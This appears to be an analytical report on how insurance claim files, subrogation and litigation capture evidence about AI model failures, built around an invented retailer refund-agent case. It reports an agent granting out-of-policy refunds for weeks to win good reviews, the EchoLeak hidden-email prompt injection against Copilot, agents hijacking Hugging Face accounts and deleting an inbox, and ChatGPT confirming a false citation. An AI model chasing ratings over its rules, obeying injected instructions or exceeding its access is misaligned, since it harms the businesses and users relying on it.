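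Comparisons of cost have the same problem. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS lists a tribunal's CAD 812 award against Air Canada, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes all four to a system confidently generating false content. But fraudsters used AI as a tool to take Arup's money, and Anthropic's settlement concerned its use of pirated books in training. The Air Canada and Google cases do concern false statements, but their figures are hard to compare because the first was awarded and the second only claimed.

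Lawyers' professional liability may be the first place where claims against deployers show up clearly. Underwriters in that market report rising losses as law firms adopt AI (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). AI mistakes are unusually easy to recognise in legal work, much easier than tracing a wrong figure in a sales forecast to a chatbot. When a firm cites a case that does not exist, the judge or the opposing lawyers can find out by looking it up, and courts have already sanctioned firms for filing invented citations.

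### What developers insure themselves

Companies that train AI models can buy little insurance relative to the lawsuits they face. According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and the company is paying it from its own funds.

According to CSIS, both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. The parent funds the captive, which pays the parent's losses and often passes part of the risk to outside insurers, known as reinsurers. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

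A captive could keep better records of AI failures than any independent insurer, because its parent already has the logs, the model and the engineers who built it. But those records would stay within one corporate group. A reinsurer might ask for evidence about a large loss, but would have little reason to ask about small losses that the captive paid alone. If developers insure themselves through captives, other insurers will see failures of their models mainly through claims by deployers, who bear much of the cost because developers' contracts limit what they owe customers.

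### Is AI uninsurable?

CSIS doubts that ordinary insurance can handle AI risks. It relies on nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed in 1982 for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied the criteria to generative AI in October 2025 and found that it clearly violated three, including the ones on the size of the largest possible loss and on how much less the insurer knows than the buyer.

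Abraham and Sharkey predict that such worries will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that silent policies already cover AI liability, and that affirmative policies will grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts to consider AI liability one category at a time. For example, liability for bodily injury or property damage involving AI need not have implications for other kinds.

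Their approach works well for losses that happen independently, such as one airline's chatbot misquoting one fare. It is less convincing for a fault in a shared model, which could lead to injury, discrimination and negligence claims at many companies in the same month. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Insurers might respond as Trout and colleagues advise, by covering independent losses and excluding shared ones. The market could then grow much as Abraham and Sharkey expect, but researchers would get the least data on the faults that affect the most companies.

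## What does a claim file record about a model failure?

Suppose a retailer's AI customer-service agent starts granting refunds that the retailer's rules do not allow. Over three weeks it grants 10,000 of them, averaging $200 each, before someone in the finance department asks why refunds have doubled. The retailer has lost $2 million and wants its insurer to cover the loss.

The case is invented, but something similar seems to have happened. *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, by the technology consultant Todd, retells a CNBC report about a customer-service agent that approved a refund outside company policy. The customer left a good review, and the agent, which aimed to get good reviews, kept approving refunds for weeks before anyone noticed.

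Most current policies would not cover this loss, for the same reasons they would not cover the hotel chain's. Armilla's cover for model errors pays for financial losses to third parties, according to FF News. But Trout and colleagues include improper refunds among the everyday losses that a healthy AI insurance market should handle. This example therefore assumes the retailer has bought the kind of policy they hope for. It covers the retailer's own losses from an agent's mistakes up to $5 million, with a $100,000 deductible. As they recommend, it excludes losses that begin with a failure of the underlying model.

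### From notice to closure

The agent makes its first improper refund on 1 March, and the finance department notices on 22 March. The retailer's risk manager calls the insurer the next day. Whoever takes the call asks what happened, when, roughly how much it cost, and whether the agent is still running. The engineers who maintain the agent are probably not on the line. After the call, the file contains a policy number, some dates, a rough figure and a sentence such as "chatbot issued refunds in error".

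Cyber insurers run round-the-clock hotlines and send in pre-approved lawyers and forensic firms. Trout and colleagues would like AI insurers to do the same, with technicians who can isolate a faulty agent or restore it to an earlier state. This would limit the loss but could also destroy evidence. If the retailer's engineers rewrite the agent's instructions and restart it before anyone saves the old ones, nobody will be able to examine the set-up that failed.

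An adjuster then checks whether the policy was in force on 1 March, whether it covers this sort of loss, and whether an exclusion applies. The adjuster also compares the facts with the retailer's application for the policy. The retailer had stated that a member of staff approved every refund above $500, and the risk manager confirms that this was true. The safeguard didn't help, because hardly any of the improper refunds were that large, but the retailer had answered honestly, so the adjuster moves on.

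The adjuster must also decide whether the retailer has suffered one loss or 10,000. The deductible applies to each loss, so if every $200 refund counts separately, the insurer owes nothing. If they all count as one, the retailer bears $100,000 and the insurer pays the rest. Policies usually have a clause that combines related losses, and insurers and policyholders have fought expensive court cases over such clauses. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should spell out what makes losses related, for instance whether similar errors from the same bad dataset count as one loss. Under wording like that, the retailer would have to show a common cause, which would give it a good reason to hand over its logs. Under looser wording, it might be enough that the same agent made all the refunds in the same three weeks.

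Meanwhile, the insurer tells the retailer by letter that it is investigating but has not agreed to pay. It also sets a reserve, which is the amount it expects the claim to cost. The adjuster might start at $1 million and raise the figure as evidence comes in, noting the date and reason each time. The Illinois General Assembly's *Records of Required Reserves*, a rule that appears to apply to title insurers, requires a chronological record of every notice that leads to such a revision. A researcher could use these notes to see when the insurer realised that the loss was serious, but not why the agent failed.

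Most of the investigation is accounting. The adjuster asks for the list of refunds, the retailer's refund rules, and its contract with the firm that supplied the agent. The retailer has claimed $2.2 million, the total of the refunds that looked wrong to its staff. A forensic accountant checks those refunds against the rules and finds that customers were entitled to $200,000, which leaves $2 million.

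The adjuster also asks why it happened, and one of the retailer's engineers writes half a page explaining that a change to the agent's instructions on 1 March led it to treat any complaint as grounds for a refund. This may be correct, but the adjuster can't check it independently, and the retailer's lawyers may have advised the engineer to keep the explanation short. Trout and colleagues warn that without mandatory logs and test results, adjusters will have "little more than the policyholder's own narrative".

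If the insurer accepts the claim in full, it pays $1.9 million, but insurance often covers only part of a loss. The broker Gallagher surveyed insurance professionals in 2026, and a fifth said their clients had suffered losses or made claims because of AI. Of these, just over half said insurance covered the losses in full, 44% said it covered part, and 3% said there was no cover. Partial payment might reflect a deductible, a low limit or a compromise after a dispute, and only a dispute would be likely to produce much evidence about the cause. A low limit could even cut an investigation short. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of $5 million in cyber cover that would pay only $500,000 of an AI claim. With that limit, the retailer's adjuster would know within days that the insurer owed the maximum, and would have no reason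 to establish whether the full loss was $1.5 million or $2 million.

Insurance regulators have rules about what a claim file must contain. *File and Record Documentation*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, requires insurers to keep all notes, working papers and correspondence that reasonably pertain to a claim, in enough detail to reconstruct the relevant events and the insurer's own actions. Insurers must keep files for the current year and the four before it, and the state's insurance commissioner can inspect them. Insurers must also be able to retrieve each claim's number, line of cover, date of loss, date of payment, and the date they accepted, denied or closed it. They don't have to be able to retrieve the cause in the same way, so a commissioner who wanted to count the claims involving AI agents might have to read the files one by one.

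### The adjuster's questions and the researcher's

The adjuster wanted to know whether the policy covered the loss, how large the loss was, and whether anyone else should pay. A safety researcher would ask which model version the agent ran on, what instructions and tools it had, which safeguards failed, and whether the same failure would happen again. The table compares these needs for the refund claim. Insurers do not publish their claim files, so the last column is an estimate based on what the adjuster would need to settle the claim.

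| Information | Does the adjuster need it? | Is it in the settled file? |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and size of the loss | Yes, to calculate the payment | Almost certainly |
| Number of improper refunds | Yes | Almost certainly, perhaps estimated from a sample |
| Number of conversations the agent handled | No, unless the policy pays on an error rate | Probably not |
| Supplier of the agent, and the contract | Yes, because the supplier might owe part of the loss | Probably |
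| Underlying model and exact version | Only if the parties dispute whether the model failed | The model's name perhaps, the version rarely |
| The agent's instructions on 1 March | Only if the parties dispute the cause | Perhaps, though it may be the corrected text |
| Records of conversations | A few, to show that the refunds were improper | A handful of examples |
| The agent's tool calls | Only the ones that paid out money | Payment records, but rarely the steps before them |
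| Safeguards | Yes, to check the retailer's application | The retailer's description, without test results |
| Technical cause | Only as far as cover depends on it | A few sentences from the retailer |
| The fix, and whether it worked | Perhaps, when the policy comes up for renewal | A description of the fix, but rarely a test of it |

Some of the missing information would be easy to add. The retailer could look up in a few minutes how many conversations the agent handled in those three weeks, which would allow a failure rate to be calculated. If the total was 400,000, the agent granted an improper refund in 2.5% of them. But the insurer would pay the same amount whatever the total, so the adjuster has no reason to ask for it.

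### What a full investigation needs

Other gaps would take more work to fill. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups, borrowing from accident investigation in fields such as aviation.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and methods, the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. The retailer's system prompt might have included an instruction to put customer satisfaction above everything else.

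Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent receives. In one of the team's examples, a support agent looks up customers' order histories through a service that limits how often it can send requests. When the agent reaches the limit, it gives generic advice. The retailer's agent might have reached a similar limit when looking up a customer's purchase date.

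Cognitive errors are mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use the term for flaws in an agent's observable behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person. If the retailer's agent treated a missing purchase date as proof that the purchase was recent, that would be an error of understanding.

All three could have contributed to the same refund, and the retailer could have prevented it by rewriting the prompt, fixing the lookup service, or programming the agent to stop whenever a date was missing. Someone reading "chatbot issued refunds in error" in a claim file could not recommend any of these fixes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to press for reports that cover all three groups, because a failure reported as "the chatbot hallucinated" could have come from a poisoned dataset, a customer's trick, or a badly written prompt.

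To find the causes, an investigator would start with the logs of inputs and outputs and look for the first improper refund. The version history would show whether the model, prompt or scaffolding had changed just before that refund. The record of tool calls, with the details of each request and reply, would show whether the order lookup was failing. The investigator could then rerun some of the conversations on the model without the retailer's prompt and software, to see whether it made the same mistake. Trout and colleagues would also check any data the retailer used to train the model further, and whether the system prompt put unreasonable pressure on the model.

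Many models write out their reasoning before they act. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, advises banks to treat this reasoning as an unverified explanation, because it may not reflect how the model arrived at its action. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge the same problem but still want developers to keep the text. It could give an investigator ideas to test with reruns. If the agent wrote "no purchase date, so assume within 30 days", the investigator could put the date back and see whether the refunds stopped.

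EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can conclude without such records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. When Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two failures would probably need different fixes.

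A good investigation would also cover the retailer's own decisions, such as why nobody noticed for three weeks. AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as its example of a risk that companies should control, and its suggested controls include transaction limits. A cap of $20,000 a day on the agent's refunds would have kept the three-week total to $420,000, whatever was wrong with the model. This may be the most useful finding for an insurer, since it could require a cap from its other policyholders without understanding why the agent failed.

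### The model's fault or the retailer's?

Under the retailer's policy, the insurer pays if the retailer set the agent up badly, but not if the underlying model failed. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a dispute over fault in which a business blames the developer, and the developer replies that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. Both can be right, and Gallagher expects developers, suppliers and deployers to share liability in many cases.

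Rerunning the conversations should help, but a model can give different answers to the same input. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, mentions an agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI lab. Li writes that the sparse audit trail and the agent's varying behaviour made it hard to reconstruct what it had done and why. Chubb warns in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that evidence becomes less certain and legal costs can rise, particularly when a claim depends on proving a defect or negligence.

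Suppose investigators rerun one of the conversations 20 times on the bare model, and it never grants the refund. At the usual 95% confidence level, the model's true rate of granting the refund could still be as high as 14%. They would need about 300 reruns without an improper refund to lower that limit to 1%. Even then the comparison would be imperfect, because the bare model has no refund tool and can only write that it would grant a refund.

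The investigators also need the right model. Ezell and colleagues say that reconstructing an incident may require the same version and settings, including the setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. Developers sometimes withdraw versions quickly. OpenAI withdrew its excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in about a week, long before an adjuster could have arranged any tests. Even with the model and all its records, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes that had looked beneficial separately had caused the problem in combination. An adjuster outside the company would be unlikely to do better.

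Better evidence might not settle the argument either. Suppose the bare model grants the improper refund in 5% of reruns, and in 40% with the retailer's prompt. The prompt made the error eight times as likely, but a more robust model might have resisted it. Both numbers would be useful to a researcher, but the adjuster still has to decide whether the loss began with a failure of the model, and the policy's wording may not make clear how.

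### Would the exclusion force insurers to find the cause?

In theory, an exclusion for model failures gives the insurer a strong incentive to investigate, since it saves $1.9 million if it can show that a model failure caused the loss. If a full technical investigation cost $150,000, it would be worth paying for when the chance of proving a model failure was above about 8%. For a claim that would cost the insurer $100,000, the same investigation would lose money even if it were certain to succeed.

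Trout and colleagues want the tools for such investigations to be available, but concede that few claims are likely to be large enough to justify using them. They also call the exclusion effectively unenforceable unless policyholders have to keep the necessary logs. The insurer usually bears the burden of proof, so without logs it would probably have to pay.

The insurer could also bargain. Its adjuster might tell the retailer that the model seems to be at fault and offer $1.5 million to avoid a long dispute. If the retailer accepts, the insurer saves $400,000 without testing anything, and the file records a settlement but no finding about the cause of the failure.

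The exclusion would also bias the explanations that do reach the file. The retailer gets nothing if the model failed and $1.9 million if its own instructions were to blame, so its engineers have a reason to find fault with the instructions. An insurer that could not prove otherwise would accept this account and pay, though it would have a reason to blame the model if it later tried to recover the money from the developer. A researcher who counted causes across many such files would conclude that deployers make most of the mistakes, and could be quite wrong.

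So the exclusion would probably produce good technical evidence in a few large, disputed claims. A detailed account of one failure can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to test for, but these claims would provide little evidence of how common that mechanism is.

Other policy terms remove even this incentive. Hopkins's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, contains a specimen exclusion much like Berkley's, which expressly includes promises made by a chatbot. Under that wording, an insurer facing a claim like Moffatt's would need to know only that the chatbot counted as AI. Armilla, which sells a competing product, tells buyers to ask whether their policy defines how to decide that AI caused a loss or leaves that to the insurer when a claim comes in. If the insurer decides, it may not need to investigate much.

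The terms are also likely to keep changing. *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Michelle Worrall of the cyber insurance firm Resilience expects frequent revisions to AI wording after an incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked accounts on the AI platform Hugging Face. If two retailers suffered the same failure a year apart, their insurers might collect quite different facts about it.

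### What insurers ask policyholders to log

An insurer could avoid many of these problems by making good logs a condition of cover. No AI policy wording published so far appears to require such logs or a technical report after an incident, though unpublished policies may. Some insurers are adding clauses that restore AI cover under specific conditions, according to the lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan. Logging would be a natural condition to include. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* also mentions an increased focus on logging and auditing AI outputs.

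Insurers could also use application forms to ask about logs. Hopkins suggests questions for these forms about who checks the system's output, what training users get, whether clients have consented to the use of their data, and how contracts divide the risk, but none about logs. A retailer could therefore answer them all well without keeping any record of what its agent did.

The most detailed public requirements come from AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. In the July 2026 version, companies should log an agent's inputs, processing steps and outputs, and track all its tool calls. Recording the full chain of an agent's actions, including human approvals and work it handed to other agents, is optional, as is protecting the logs against tampering. So a retailer could meet the standard and still lack some of the records an investigator would want. The standard mentions root cause analysis only as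 an example of good quality management.

myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a third-party copy of the logging requirement, lists it as mandatory, with a check every 12 months. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or settings. A screenshot shows that the retailer had switched logging on when somebody took it, but not that the logs were complete in March. A draft requirement from HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, is more specific about the model. It lists the exact input and output, the time, the user's account, where the request came from, and the version of the model, which is the detail most likely to be missing from the retailer's file.

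AIUC-1 requires only that the company choose an appropriate retention period. That choice could matter more than anything else for the refund claim. If the retailer deletes its logs after 30 days and the adjuster asks for them on 10 April, everything from before 11 March is gone. The adjuster would see the later refunds, which probably all look alike, but not the day the agent changed its behaviour. The developer may not have a copy either. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic let approved customers opt out of having their data stored at all.

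Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured report before they settle a major claim. That would help with the retailer's $2 million loss, but a full report would cost too much for a $50,000 one. A cheaper rule would require every policyholder, on the day it notifies the insurer, to save the model version, the agent's instructions and tool permissions, and the logs it still has. An engineer could do this in an afternoon. The insurer would not need to analyse the material, but someone else could later if the same failure appeared in other claims.

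## Would insurers pursue model developers to recover what they pay?

The insurer has paid the retailer $1.9 million for the improper refunds, and the retailer has covered the $100,000 deductible. If the underlying model helped cause the loss, the insurer could try to recover its money from the developer through subrogation. A few sentences from the retailer's engineer may be enough to settle a claim, but to win against the developer, the insurer would have to prove what was wrong with the model, which requires much better evidence.

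A lawsuit would also let the insurer demand evidence that nothing else in the handling of a claim can force a developer to hand over. Before a trial in an American court, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. The insurer could ask for the developer's test results, its record of changes to the model, and complaints from other customers about the same fault. Experts for each side would then look for errors in the other's explanation. One lawsuit might therefore explain a failure better than hundreds of settled claim files.

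### The rights an insurer takes over

After an insurer pays for a policyholder's own loss under first-party cover, it takes over the policyholder's claim against the developer and can demand no more than the policyholder could have. The developer can also use every defence that would have worked against the policyholder, for instance that the policyholder wrote bad instructions, sued too late, or agreed in advance to limit the damages.

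Recovery under liability cover is less direct. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, a customer falls ill, and the pharmacy's insurer pays the customer $1 million. The insurer can then seek contribution from the developer, which is a part of the payment based on the developer's share of the fault. If a court put 30% of the fault on the developer, the insurer would recover $300,000. The insurer could instead seek indemnity, which would make the developer repay the full amount, but this usually requires a contract in which the developer agreed to do so. The law-firm article *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* predicts that AI lawsuits will involve several defendants, each with its own insurers, and indemnity claims between them.

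To get contribution from the developer, the insurer usually has to show that the developer was also liable to the customer. During the customer's lawsuit, the pharmacy's lawyers argue that the chatbot was reasonably safe, but the insurer later has to argue that the model inside it was defective. The developer could then quote the pharmacy's own experts in reply. An insurer that foresees this has a reason to keep early technical reports short.

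The retailer's policy creates a different problem: it excludes losses that begin with a failure of the model. If the insurer pays for such a loss and then sues the developer, the developer can argue that the insurer never owed the money. Courts generally deny subrogation to a "volunteer", meaning someone who paid without having to. This defence may fail, because courts are often lenient towards an insurer that paid in good faith, and because a model can contribute to a loss without starting it. But an insurer that enforces the exclusion will make few payments that it could recover from developers. Suppose that the retailer's policy does not contain the exclusion.

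### What developers agree to pay

The insurer's prospects now depend mainly on the retailer's contract with the developer. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Most the developer can owe | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the 12 months before the event |
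| Exceptions to that cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Promises about quality | None; outputs come "as is" | The service will materially match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
| Outsiders' claims the developer covers | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Those over its inputs or prohibited uses | Those over its inputs, outputs, applications or breaches of the agreement |
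| Where disputes go | A single arbitrator | A single arbitrator |

Both companies also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, though OpenAI makes a few exceptions. ConductAtlas' January 2026 archived copy of the *OpenAI Business Terms* still contains OpenAI's exclusion, and the archive's automated summary gives the same 12-month cap. If an arbitrator treated the retailer's refunds as an indirect loss, the insurer might recover nothing.

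Anthropic's cap expressly covers claims for negligence and defective products, so the insurer could not avoid it by suing on those grounds. Even without the cap, the economic loss rule in American law usually requires a business that has lost only money, like the retailer, to rely on its contract. Both contracts make the customer responsible for checking that outputs suit its purpose, so the insurer would also struggle to show that the developer had breached its contract.

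Under OpenAI's terms, the pharmacy's insurer could even end up paying OpenAI's costs instead of recovering money from it. If the pharmacy's customer sued OpenAI as well, OpenAI could ask the pharmacy to cover its costs, because the claim concerned an application that the pharmacy had built. The pharmacy might then claim those costs from its own insurer.

### Would a suit pay for itself?

Suppose the retailer paid the developer $150,000 in the year before the loss. The insurer thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, and the case would cost $200,000. These figures and the $2 million loss are invented.

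With the cap, the insurer can win at most $150,000, so its expected recovery is 40% of that, or $60,000. It would lose $140,000 on average by suing. Even if it were certain to win, it would spend $50,000 more than it got back. Without the cap, the expected recovery is 40% of $2 million, or $800,000, and the insurer would gain $600,000 on average by suing.

This slightly overstates the insurer's recovery, because the retailer still has to recover its $100,000 deductible. In many American states, the insurer can't keep anything until the policyholder has recovered its whole loss, unless the policy says otherwise. The retailer could therefore take the first $100,000 of a capped $150,000 award, leaving the insurer with $50,000.

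At the same odds and costs, a case breaks even when the insurer could win $500,000. Under a 12-month cap, it could win that much only if the policyholder spends at least $500,000 a year on the model, however large the loss. Companies that spend that much may also be able to negotiate better terms. Any lawsuits would therefore tend to involve the biggest deployers, and a small business's disastrous loss would leave no evidence of this kind.

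The exception for gross negligence in OpenAI's terms could change an insurer's mind. Proving gross negligence would lift the cap, so even a 10% chance of proving it would be worth $200,000, enough to cover the costs. The insurer might have to show that the developer released the model knowing it had a serious fault. Documents showing that would also be very useful to safety researchers. But the insurer would have to estimate its chances before seeing any documents, and arbitrators usually allow less disclosure than courts do.

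A fault that affected many policyholders could also be worth pursuing. OpenAI's terms bar customers from combining their disputes in a class action, but if at least 25 claimants with the same lawyers file similar demands within 90 days, one arbitrator hears them together in batches of up to 50. Suppose an insurer had paid 30 retailers for the same fault, and each retailer's claim against OpenAI was capped at $150,000. The insurer could recover at most $4.5 million, and a 40% chance of winning that would be worth $1.8 million. This assumes the arbitrator would count the insurer as 30 claimants, which nobody seems to have tested. The insurer would also have to notice that the 30 losses had a common cause, and its claim files might not show this.

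Many deployers don't buy from a developer directly. If the retailer got its agent from a supplier, the insurer would probably have to pursue the supplier, whose contract is likely to have a cap too. The supplier could then claim against the developer, but its contract with the developer would limit what it could recover.

### Other reasons not to sue

The insurer may have waived subrogation in advance, as in the Austin construction policy, often because the policyholder's business partners demanded it. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms appear to include an express waiver, though for a customer who pays modest fees, the liability cap has nearly the same effect. Anthropic's terms void any transfer of the customer's rights without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could argue that this clause blocks an insurer's claim, though courts often distinguish subrogation from a voluntary transfer.

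An insurer also generally cannot sue its own policyholder over a risk it agreed to cover. This rule clearly applies when the same policy covers both the retailer and the developer. If the developer has a separate liability policy with the retailer's insurer, courts may allow the suit, but the insurer would then owe the developer most of what it won under that policy. Most deployments use models from three developers, so an insurer that covered all three could face this conflict in most of its AI claims.

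Even an insurer with no such conflict may want to stay on good terms with developers. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to partner with the big developers, who could tell them which model version a policyholder runs, how often its agent takes high-impact actions, and how often safeguards block its requests. This data could cover every policyholder that agreed to share it, including those that never made a claim. An insurer that relied on a developer's data for pricing would hesitate to sue that developer over a $2 million loss.

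### The nearest case so far

As of early December 2026, no insurer is publicly known to have used subrogation to recover an AI loss from a model developer. A few cases may have gone through private arbitration, but the lack of public ones is unsurprising given the contracts and the small number of AI claims.

In the nearest case, the insurer itself was the injured party. According to *Insurance company Nippon Life just sued OpenAI for $10.3 million*, a woman who had settled a disability claim asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's advice, fired the lawyer, and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case. When a judge refused, she started a new case and filed dozens of motions that Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. *Insurance Coverage and Bad Faith*, a law firm's commentary, adds that one filing cited Carr v. Gateway, a case that did not exist as described. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the case,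 it confirmed the false citation.

Nippon is suing over its own costs, so this is not subrogation, but the case illustrates that the caps in business contracts bind only the companies that agreed to them. If a health insurer pays for the pharmacy customer's hospital stay, it takes over the customer's rights. Because the customer never signed a contract with the developer, the insurer can sue in open court for the full amount, and the economic loss rule does not bar the suit because the customer was injured. Insurers that have never sold an AI policy may therefore have the most promising suits against developers.

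Insurers would still have to prove their case. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract Robinette posted on a law blog, Mark Geistfeld writes that many tort scholars think it will usually be infeasible to prove negligence or a defect when AI causes harm. He says mainstream theory therefore favours strict liability, which would make companies that sell AI pay for the harm it causes even if nobody proves they were careless. Geistfeld objects that people would then pay twice for insurance, since many victims already have health cover. Strict liability would make more suits worth bringing, but insurers would need to prove only that the AI caused the harm, so researchers might not learn what the developer did wrong.

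### How much a court can compel

The copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers have brought against OpenAI shows how much an American court can order a developer to disclose. The Times sued in December 2023. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that in May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including those of paying customers who connect their own software to its models. OpenAI had previously kept these customers' logs for 30 days. A similar order would solve one of the problems with the refund claim, but only if it came before the logs expired.

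In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). OpenAI had offered to search for relevant conversations and produce only those. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*), and OpenAI says it complied (*Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*). In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs and parts of its president's journal (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

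The 20 million conversations are close to what a safety researcher would ask for. They are a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). An error that occurred once in a million conversations should appear about 20 times, and the researcher could calculate its rate because the total number of conversations is known. However, the sample excludes business customers, so it would not include conversations with a retailer's refund agent.

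The publishers dispute that the sample is sound. In a motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had requested, and redacted the rest so heavily that they were unusable. They also accuse the company of wrongly telling the court that it had no efficient way to search its data. OpenAI in turn accuses the Times of aggressive and unreasonable tactics.

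The publishers say it took at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences to get this far. Their lawyers and experts could examine the training data only in one room in San Francisco, on laptops that OpenAI provided. The court also declined, for now, to make OpenAI produce or list certain internal evaluations from after the lawsuits began. The publishers can afford this litigation because they are claiming for 10.8 million works. An insurer that spread its $200,000 budget over 14 motions would have about $14,000 for each and nothing left for experts.

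### Where the evidence ends up

Even when an insurer obtains good evidence, researchers may never see it. Judges commonly issue protective orders, which let the parties use confidential material only for the case and often require them to return or destroy it afterwards. The judges ordered OpenAI to hand over the conversations partly because, they said, a protective order already safeguarded users' privacy. OpenAI says that only the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants may see the conversations, and that the Times may not publish them. Under a similar order, an insurer might have to remove the best evidence from its own claim file.

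Litigation does bring out some material. In September 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) described newly public records in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products. Those records are useful in a dispute about markets, but they don't explain why a model makes mistakes. The testimony about what OpenAI could search is closer to the technical questions, but it was still largely redacted in public documents when The New York Times (2026) reported on the sanctions motion. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in early November, almost three years after the Times sued, the court had yet to rule on the main copyright questions.

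Most civil cases settle before trial, often on confidential terms. A developer has an added reason to settle if the insurer holds damaging documents, since other insurers could use them too. The developer might offer more than the claim is worth in exchange for confidentiality, and the insurer, which wants its money back, has little reason to refuse.

Smaller disputes between insurers may produce hardly any evidence. Many American insurers have agreed to send routine subrogation claims against one another's policyholders to an industry body, Arbitration Forums, instead of suing. Its arbitrators generally decide from short written files and don't publish their reasoning. This works for a car crash, where the police report and photographs may settle who was at fault. If the retailer's insurer brought a $60,000 claim against a supplier's insurer this way, the file might contain only an invoice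 and the retailer's half-page explanation.

### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a case under it.

The directive would not help with the refund claim. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data. It excludes professional data and property used only for work. The retailer is a company that lost money, so its insurer would still depend on the contract. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have added disclosure rules for some fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

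If somebody is injured, however, the developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes that person, and an insurer that has compensated the person can take over the claim. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence to the extent necessary and proportionate. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the developer can try to rebut this. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant has shown that this is likely.

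If these rules raised an insurer's chance of winning from 40% to 60% (another invented figure) and the case still cost $200,000, the smallest loss worth suing over would fall from $500,000 to about $333,000. A health insurer could gain, but the pharmacy's liability insurer might not, because a liability cap in the pharmacy's contract with the developer could still hold. The ban on contractual limits protects the injured person, but national law governs how companies share the cost among themselves.

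The same rules could let a developer keep the cause of a failure private. If disclosing its internal tests would hurt it more than losing the case, it can withhold them, accept the presumption of a defect and pay. An insurer can also win without showing how the system failed, if the court accepts that the system was too complex to explain. Courts must also protect any trade secrets a developer discloses. But the directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, so if a few insurers take cases that far, researchers could at least read what the judges found.

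## Which failures would claims records miss or show too late?

Courts and adjusters investigate a failure only after someone claims money for it, and most AI failures never lead to a claim. A failure results in a paid claim only if someone notices it and traces a loss to it, the loss exceeds the deductible, the policyholder reports it, and the policy covers it.

Suppose businesses use two models, A and B, for a million tasks each in a year. The table follows each model's failures through those steps, using invented percentages.

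| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Someone notices | 3,000 (30%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| Someone can trace a loss to the failure | 150 (5%) | 150 (5%) |
| The loss exceeds the deductible | 60 (40%) | 60 (40%) |
| The policyholder reports it | 30 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
| The policy covers it | 18 (60%) | 18 (60%) |

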